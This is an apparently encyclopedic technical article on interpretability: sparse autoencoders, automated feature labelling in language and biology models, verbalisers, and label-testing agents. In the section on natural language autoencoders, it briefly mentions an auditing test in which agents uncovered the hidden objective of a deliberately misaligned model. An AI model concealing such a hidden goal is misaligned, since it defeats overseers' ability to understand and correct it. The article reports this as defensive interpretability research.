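# Automated labelling and search of learned features in language, protein and genome models

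## What learned features are and why their labelling is automated

Automated labelling of learned features is a method for describing in words what happens inside a large neural network. A trained network holds its information as long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret by reading them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, use a second, smaller network to break these lists down into learned features. These are units that are active on some inputs but zero on most, and they often match something a person can name, such as Hebrew text or legal language. One network can yield millions of features, so a language model writes a short description, or label, for each, and other programs test and search the labels. The method was first developed on models of English text. Researchers now also apply it to models of proteins and DNA, partly in the hope of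 finding biology that nobody has described yet.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each place in the list is one neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds at that token. The obvious way to interpret a layer is to collect the passages that activate each neuron strongly and see what they have in common.

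The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

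The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions. It can do this by representing a concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. These directions can overlap. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others. Interference does little damage as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case because many concepts, such as Korean or HTTP requests, are absent from most text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks learn this arrangement when the concepts they need are rare enough.

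Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a simple counterexample. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. Their explanation uses a single on/off neuron and four contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.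 Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that the methods described next can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding such features therefore does not prove that the superposition account is right, though neurons are a poor unit for labelling whichever explanation holds.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for finding better units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one. It takes an internal state *x*, rewrites it as a much longer list of feature activations *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

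$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ checks for one feature, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The columns together form the dictionary. In the original recipe, training minimises

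$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the feature activations, with λ setting the price of using them. Without the second term nothing would stop the SAE from using hundreds of features for every token, and these would be no easier to read than neurons.

A numerical example of this mechanism uses three directions in two dimensions, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: citations along (1, 0), Korean text along (−0.5, 0.87) and HTTP requests along (−0.5, −0.87). The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the first neuron responds to all three concepts. Suppose also that the SAE's encoder and decoder use exactly these directions, with no biases. A Korean passage of strength 2 gives the state *x* = (−1, 1.73). The dot products of *x*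 with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU changes to 0, 2 and 0. Only the Korean feature is active, and multiplying its direction by 2 recovers *x* exactly.

If a citation of strength 2 occurs together with Korean of strength 1, the state is (1.5, 0.87) and the three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE detects the citation at strength 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the Korean, giving a squared reconstruction error of 0.75. If all three concepts occur at equal strength, their directions cancel and the state is (0, 0), which no method could distinguish from an empty input. The SAE's success therefore depends on concepts being sparse, which is an assumption about the network and its data.

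The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 0.2, the best activation for the pure Korean passage is 1.9 instead of the correct 2, because lowering it slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Later designs avoid this by controlling sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so *K* = 1 would leave the 2 in the example unchanged. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU for Google's open collection of SAEs on its Gemma 3 language models, with targets of 10 to 150 active features at a time. It calls the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the network is thought to represent. Most other papers call both "features", which makes it easy to forget that a learned feature is the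 product of a fitting procedure and may not be something the network itself has.

### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of that work, compares dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution of the picture. The largest dictionaries are far bigger. Shi and colleagues mention one of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million are ever active. They warn against reading such a figure as a count of what the model contains.

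When the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. The standard example of this feature splitting is a "math" feature that becomes "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm to labelling because both features are easy to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful possibility, in which two features divide mathematical terms between them with no discernible pattern. Each feature looks fine alone, so a test that examines features one at a time cannot detect the problem.

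A split does not necessarily reflect finer structure in the network, because splitting can lower the training loss even when the data has no such structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from just two clusters. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 features still had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

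Feature absorption is worse for labels. Chanin and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of words, and found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Measured against a classifier trained directly for that letter, its F1 score, which combines the share of its responses that are correct with the share of correct cases it catches, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But the feature did not activate on the word "short". The information about the letter had moved into a more specific feature for "short", which was active there and whose direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but made no significant difference when the researchers first removed the S component.

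The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Every time "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true. A faithful SAE would activate two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. An SAE that folds both directions into the "short" feature needs only that one, at a strength of about 1.4, and reconstructs the state just as exactly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy setting with four known concepts on directions at right angles. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one of them occurred only together with another. Absorption therefore does not depend on superposition. Tuning does not remove it either, since it appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, and more so in wide and very sparse ones. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the state alone. Shi and colleagues report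 that it cut the absorption rate on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05, with slightly worse reconstruction.

The label "words beginning with S" may therefore be correct for every example used to write it and still be wrong about "short". A search for texts that contain the concept would miss some of them, and a reader couldn't tell from the label which ones.

### Models of proteins and genomes

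The same ideas apply to protein and genome models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, each represented by a letter. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue and corresponds to a token in text. A protein language model is trained on large collections of natural protein sequences to predict hidden residues from the rest. A genome language model is trained in a similar way on DNA, which is written in four letters, one per base, and learns to predict the next base or a hidden one.

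An SAE takes only lists of numbers as input, so the same method works on language, protein and genome models. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, and expanded each layer of 320 neurons into more than 10,000 features. As in language models, far more features than neurons matched a recognisable concept.

Learned features are harder to interpret in protein and genome models than in language models. If the passages that activate a feature contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", anyone who knows English can see that the feature has to do with mathematics. For a protein feature, the corresponding passages are strings of letters in which even a biologist sees little without further information. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region of certain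 DNA-cutting enzymes that is hundreds of residues long. Some features respond to residues that are far apart along the chain and touch only once the protein has folded, so the pattern is visible only on a three-dimensional structure. Three features in one cluster are all active around the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes, and differ only in which part of the site activates them most. Simon and Zou note that judging such features takes domain expertise, which makes evaluation harder than in language or vision. Databases of known sites and structures supply some of the missing context. DNA is no easier to interpret, since most of the human genome does not code for protein and an untrained reader cannot tell from the letters where a gene begins.

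### Why people cannot label the features by hand

Even in English, there are too many features to label by hand. According to Kim and colleagues, a dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and researchers usually inspect around a hundred by hand. That is 0.6% of the smaller dictionary and 0.04% of the larger. At five minutes per feature, one person would need almost 1,400 hours to label the smaller dictionary and about 22,000 hours, or some eleven working years, to label the larger. Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries of both sizes for every layer of five models, and dictionaries of a million features for four layers in each. A sample of a hundred is enough to estimate what share of the features a person can make sense of, but finding the features for a particular concept requires a label on all of them.

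The first descriptions of single units came from people who inspected image models such as Inception v1 by eye. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and then to score the labels. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. It listed polysemantic neurons as one possible obstacle. Researchers then looked for better units. That September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied OpenAI's scoring method to SAE features. In October, Bricken and colleagues reported that features scored higher than neurons, both with automated scoring and with a human judge who did not know which was which. A year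 later, InterPLM applied the approach to protein models.

The evidence on such labels addresses two questions. The first is whether the label fits the feature, meaning that the feature is active on the inputs the label describes and on no others. The second is whether the feature corresponds to anything that the model uses or that exists in nature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) made a similar distinction early on, between observing when a neuron is active and intervening on it to test whether it carries the concept in the model's computation.

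A label that scores well does not necessarily explain how the model works. OpenAI pointed out that such a label may describe a mere correlation and fail on unfamiliar text, and Shi and colleagues note that a feature that is easy to describe in words need not play any part in what the network does. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns that evolution has preserved and have not learned the underlying physics, so a protein feature can be real, and the model can rely on it, without revealing a mechanism. For language models, Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

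## How a pipeline writes a label

Most pipelines write labels from examples. They run a large amount of text through the model, record where each feature is active, select some passages for each feature, and have a language model, called the explainer, describe what those passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline of this kind, with a code library named delphi, and applies it to SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 9B, from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. The choices at each step affect how much of a feature's behaviour the label covers, and whether the feature gets a label at all.

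### Collecting activations

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through the model in passages of 256 tokens. Fewer than 60 of the SAE's features were active at each token, and the pipeline stored their activations and positions, so a single run over the corpus collected data for every feature in the dictionary.

A feature that is never active in the corpus gets no label. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries of 131,000 features, an average of 15% of features per layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Most of the never-active features did activate on longer passages or a different corpus. The share that was never active fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, and to 1% with the Pile, a collection closer to the SAEs' training data, even in passages of 256 tokens. In dictionaries of 16,000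 features, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to contain more features that are specific to particular kinds of text, which makes the choice of corpus more important.

### Choosing the examples

A feature can be active in thousands of passages, but the explainer receives only 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. A feature that depends on a longer stretch of text is therefore likely to get a poor label. Using longer excerpts would require showing fewer of them or paying for a more capable explainer.

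Pipelines commonly pick the 40 passages in one of three ways. Top sampling takes the passages with the highest activations. Random sampling draws from all passages in which the feature is active. Quantile sampling sorts those passages by activation, divides them into ten equal groups and takes the same number from each.

Top examples often share an obvious theme, but they are a small part of what a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 feature whose top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in settings from chemistry to data processing. A label written from the whole range of activations also mentioned zones and cushions, as well as "buff" and the television character Buffy. The researchers tested both labels by having a second model, the scorer, use them to predict where the feature is active. In detection, the scorer picks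 out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens fit the label. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either test. The narrow label scored 0.74 in detection and 0.80 in fuzzing, and the broad one scored 0.93 and 0.95. The broad label predicts better, but it combines a meaning with a spelling instead of describing a single concept, which suggests that the feature responds to both.

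Sampling widely can also hide a pattern. Another feature's top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the resulting label scored 0.89 in both detection and fuzzing. From random examples, the explainer wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label fits almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.54 in detection and 0.57 in fuzzing. The prompt requires every answer to end with a label, so the explainer has to write one even when it finds no pattern.

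Across more than 500 features, the sampling methods differed modestly, with median fuzzing scores of 0.73 for top examples, 0.76 for random ones and 0.77 for quantiles. Scores varied much more from feature to feature. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Labels from top examples worked better for ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but worse for recognising weak activations. A test that uses only top passages would not detect this weakness.

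### From examples to a label

In the prompt, double angle brackets surround the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gives their activations. One sample excerpt reads "he was <<over the moon>> to find", with activations of 5, 6 and 9 for the three marked words. Under the instructions, the explainer must briefly describe what the marked text has in common, may ignore uninformative examples, and may not list several possible labels. A few solved cases show the expected form.

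Paulo and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with a feature whose excerpts include "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A label of "the word *return*" would miss the last two, so the explainer needs a more general label. Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. The second part fits the excerpts well, but the first is too broad, since it would include "walked forward", and slightly wrong, since "a return" is a noun. The explainer was given only passages in which the feature was active, so its input did not show where the pattern stops. Only the later scoring step, which adds passages where the feature is inactive, can reveal that a label is too broad.

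The other settings that Paulo and colleagues tried made little difference, apart from the size of the explainer. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Leaving out the activation values lowered the score by 0.01. Having the explainer reason step by step took longer and did not help. Their standard explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.76, against 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

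Labels that a person wrote for 100 features also scored 0.75 in fuzzing. This could mean that explainers are already as good as people, or that fuzzing is too coarse to show the difference. Simulation results favour the second explanation. In this more demanding test, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the human labels scored 0.36, against 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude.

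### Labels from the effect on the output

These labels all describe what activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by what they cause. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, but a word about reputation is likely to come next in all of them. Its ordinary label scored only 0.6 in detection. The researchers also amplified a sample of features and gave an explainer the next tokens that became more likely. The effects of features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe. A low label score may therefore mean that a feature has a clear role in the output, which the pipeline missed because it used only the input.

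Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of writing labels from effects. The first, VocabProj, uses the last step of the language model. This step multiplies the final internal state by a matrix $W_U$, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives each token a score, or logit. VocabProj applies the same step to the feature's direction $v_f$:

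$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the vectors for "war", "battle" and "tea" are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.7). Ignoring normalisation, the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1, so the feature promotes "war" and "battle". The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label from them.

The second method, TokenChange, measures the feature's effect on the output by experiment. It runs 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens through the model, then repeats the run with the feature held at a high activation. The explainer receives the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Unlike VocabProj, which covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, TokenChange also includes its effects through later layers.

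Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. In the output test, a judge model saw a label and three sets of generated texts, and had to pick the set produced while the feature was amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. On SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the running state that each layer adds to, labels from top examples passed in 49% of cases, VocabProj labels in 57% and TokenChange labels in 55%. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and a label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. Labels from top examples did better than the other two kinds on this test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best. On Gemma 2, these ensembles improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

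Output-based labels trail top-example labels on the input test by an amount that depends heavily on the SAE. On the Gemma 2 residual stream, labels that combined VocabProj and TokenChange were only 3.5 points behind labels from top examples. On SAEs for the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which process each token separately, VocabProj labels passed in 6% of cases and top-example labels in 40%. The top-example labels came from a basic recipe with five sentences per feature, so these comparisons don't test Paulo and colleagues' broader sampling.

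The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words the feature promotes. One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither description is enough alone, but together they point to expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features, counting only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases, and in 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in the remaining 13 they had no clear relation.

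Output labels can also help with features that do not activate on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from their associated tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just a start marker and one token. These features can therefore activate, but such prompts are too unlike normal text to show much about what the features do in practice.

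Both methods rely on tokens that have meaning individually. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the methods may work less well for features that words do not express naturally, such as a position in the text. A protein language model's vocabulary is little more than the twenty amino acids, so a list of promoted tokens would give an explainer much less information.

### Labels from the weights alone

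VocabProj needs no text, but it needs an explainer to turn tokens into a description. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) leave out the explainer and treat the token list as the result. They compute two lists for each feature. The output list comes from the decoder direction, as in VocabProj. The input list shows which tokens should switch the feature on, and comes from comparing the feature's encoder direction with the model's initial vector for each token.

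A program then uses three measures to check whether a list is coherent. The top ten tokens should be similar in spelling, the model should represent them with similar vectors, and the feature's effect should be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" on its list. Another has "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which are spelled alike but share no obvious meaning. The spelling measure can also give low scores to features for concepts such as mathematics, whose typical words are spelled very differently.

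On average, 24% of the output lists in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three checks. These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one chosen layer pass each measure. The pattern across layers stayed much the same under other thresholds, so it is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, coherent input lists are common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent output lists are almost absent at first and exceed 50% in the final layer. A label based only on outputs would therefore miss what most early features in this model respond to.

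Liu and Deng had a language model judge the same lists, and its judgements mostly matched the program's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also set features to zero during real runs and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. Features with coherent lists had a larger effect than matched features without them in 88–100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 against 0.02 to 0.13. This confirms that the weights predict a real effect, but the size of the gap is partly due to how the features were chosen, because one of the three measures selects features whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

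Some features have a function that no list of tokens would show. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and certain features mainly affect which tokens the heads in the next layer attend to. Liu and Deng removed features whose weights indicated that they direct attention from a token. This changed the attention pattern more than removing matched features did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. An example-based pipeline would still label such a feature according to the text around it, which would miss its function.

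### Models trained to describe internal states

Another approach is to train a language model to write the label directly from the feature's direction. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) did this for Google's Gemma 3 models and the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, using training data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with automatically written labels. The researchers first inspected 200 random features from one dictionary of 262,000 by hand. For 155 of them, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The sample covers a single layer and reflects one team's judgement, but all 200 features had labels, and having a label did not show that a feature had a clear pattern or that the label was correct.

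Meng and colleagues therefore had a language model filter the data. It kept only features whose examples shared a clear pattern that the label described, which left up to 48,000 pairs per dictionary for training. To train the verbaliser, the researchers gave a Gemma model a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and added the feature's direction to the internal state at the last four tokens:

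$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here *h* is the normal state, $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the states at those tokens, and α = 0.2 sets the strength. The layers after this point learned to produce the Neuronpedia label. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the direction kept its meaning. After training, the verbaliser can write a label of up to 15 tokens from a direction alone.

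The best version used Gemma 3 27B at layer 16. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of 1,000 unseen features that met the training standard, as scored by a judge model, up from 2% before training. Agreement reached 80.5% on 200 high-quality features from the start of the dictionary, the part that nested training favours. It was much lower for late layers (27% at layer 53) and for the smallest model, which never exceeded 20% on the standard test set. Without more training, the verbaliser reached 64% agreement on a second dictionary for the same layer.

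Agreement is a weak measure of accuracy. The judge accepted labels that were broader, narrower or only closely associated. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbaliser's is "forever", the token that activates the feature most strongly in every example. The judge's verdict doesn't show which label is better. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness, and that the verbaliser may inherit errors from its training labels. Because of the filtering, the verbaliser was also trained only on features with a clear pattern, and tested mainly on such features, so it never learned to report that a feature has no clear pattern. If the hand check is representative, features without one are the most common kind.

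Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not use features. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, describes a model's whole internal state at one token in a few short paragraphs. One modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the state into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a state. The NLA can't be trained on correct descriptions because nobody knows what they are. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *natural language autoencoders*, instead defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct the state, but from a list of feature activations rather than text.

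Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text passages, focusing on what a model would use to predict the next token, and the two copies learn to convert between these summaries and the corresponding states. Then reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for text that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor goes on learning. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

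$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage typically reached 0.3–0.4 and the second 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tasks with known answers, though sometimes only slightly: on a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

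Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed the model's state from each version, and added the difference to the model's actual state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, AI agents had to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. With an NLA, they could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

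The main weakness of NLAs is that their output includes fabricated claims. For example, the NLA wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. However, they could check only claims about the text. There is no such check for claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA.

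The training objective does not require the text to be readable either. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The final versions showed little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. A more basic concern is that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the state does not contain. An SAE label can also be wrong, but anyone can check it against the passages that activate the feature.

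Neither kind of verbaliser carries over easily to protein or genome models. Both start from a model that can already write English, which a protein model cannot do. Meng and colleagues connected smaller models to their 27B verbaliser with a learned linear map, but they trained the map by running the same text through both models.

### What the methods cost

The papers report costs in different units and for different parts of the work:

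| Method | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (Paulo and colleagues) | $200 per million features | Writing the labels |
| Top examples (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations | MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, using 3.2 million tokens of text |
| VocabProj (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations | The same features, without text |
| TokenChange (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 9.9 × 10¹³ operations | The same features, using 32 short excerpts |
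| SAEVerbalizer (Meng and colleagues) | About 2 hours on four A100 GPUs | Training the 27B verbaliser |
| NLA (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs | Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B |

The figure of $200 per million features, or a fiftieth of a cent each, is probably too low. Paulo and colleagues also estimate that a detection test costs $588 per 100,000 features, at about 17,000 tokens per feature, which implies a price of roughly 34 cents per million tokens. At that price, the 40 excerpts alone would cost about $435 per million features. Labels are still very cheap by this estimate, and testing them costs several times as much as writing them.

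VocabProj uses less than a hundredth of the compute needed to run the corpus, though every method in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison also has to run the explainer. Their figure for TokenChange is hard to reconcile with the procedure, which needs a new run of 1,024 tokens for each feature. About 3,000 features would therefore use as many tokens as the corpus run that serves the whole dictionary. TokenChange seems to need little compute for a handful of features, but not for all of them.

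A trained SAEVerbalizer needs only a short prompt for each new label. But its training data came from an example-based pipeline followed by filtering, which Meng and colleagues describe as expensive, so the savings depend on reusing the verbalizer for other dictionaries. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every state it describes, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. An SAE feature, by contrast, needs to be labelled only once, and the SAE can then apply that label to any amount of new text.

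## How agents test labels and search for concepts

An explainer that writes a label in one pass is given only passages in which the feature is active, so it has to guess where the pattern stops. An agent, here a language model that works in a loop, can test its guesses. It proposes a label, writes new text, runs the text through the model under study, reads the feature's activation and chooses what to try next. Researchers have built agents to improve the label of a known feature and to find the feature for a given concept among the tens of thousands in a dictionary.

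### Testing a label on new text

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides label testing among four roles, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5. The explainer reads the ten passages that activate the feature most and writes several competing labels, at least one of which must concern what does not activate the feature. For each label, the designer writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the label is right. The model under study processes the sentence, and the analyser compares the activation with the prediction. The analyser accepts the label if the activation is strong and rejects it if repeated tests fail. After a partial match, it revises the label and orders a new test. A fourth verdict, "refute", keeps the label despite its name and calls for a different sentence to find out why the first one failed. Once the analyser has accepted or rejected every label, or the turns run out,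 the reviewer combines the accepted labels into one description, which can have several parts if the feature is polysemantic.

One feature of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B had a label on Neuronpedia about English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Ten top passages that all contain "can't" fit both labels equally well, so rereading them could not have shown which was more accurate. SAGE also tested a Gemma 2 2B feature about locks in computer code, which stop parallel tasks from interfering with one another. The feature was active on Python, C++ and Java code but not on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

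Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share that bring the feature to at least half its highest activation in the top passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on other passages. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

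The smaller gain, in predictive accuracy, is the safer estimate of SAGE's improvement. SAGE writes sentences and checks whether they activate the feature throughout its run, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. Generative accuracy also favours narrow labels. If a feature responded to both "can't" and "cannot", the label "can't" would still score perfectly, because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. Such a label would lower predictive accuracy, which rose only from about 0.66 to 0.68 on Qwen3 4B. With ten features per layer, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

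Some of the resulting labels are precise but not easy to understand. The description of another Qwen3 feature combines the word "amnesty" with a group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster". This may well record the tests accurately, but it is hard to say what concept, if any, it describes.

### Close counterexamples

The quality of the negative examples, texts that should not activate the feature, limits how good a test of this kind can be. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. They therefore look for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

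Random negatives can fail to expose a label that is too broad, such as "negative contractions" for the "can't" feature. If one ordinary sentence in fifty contains "won't", "don't" or a similar contraction, 20 random negatives have a two-in-three chance of including none of them, and the label passes without a mistake. If the negatives are instead sentences similar to "I can't come tonight", many will contain "won't" or "don't", and the label will wrongly predict activation on each. Ma and colleagues report that their close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the labels by replacing the single sentence with a structured list of components, and by having the explainer explore revisions as a branching tree instead of a single chain.

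### InterpAgent's revisions

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines labelling and search in a system called InterpAgent. The labelling half starts from a one-pass label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. It then scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a language model's rating of how well the label fits the top passages, and two statistics on the gap in activation between the two sets of prompts. InterpAgent ranks competing labels on each measure, averages the ranks, and uses the weakest measures to decide what to revise. Poor detection, for instance, suggests that the label is too broad. If two labels with different meanings both remain well supported, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

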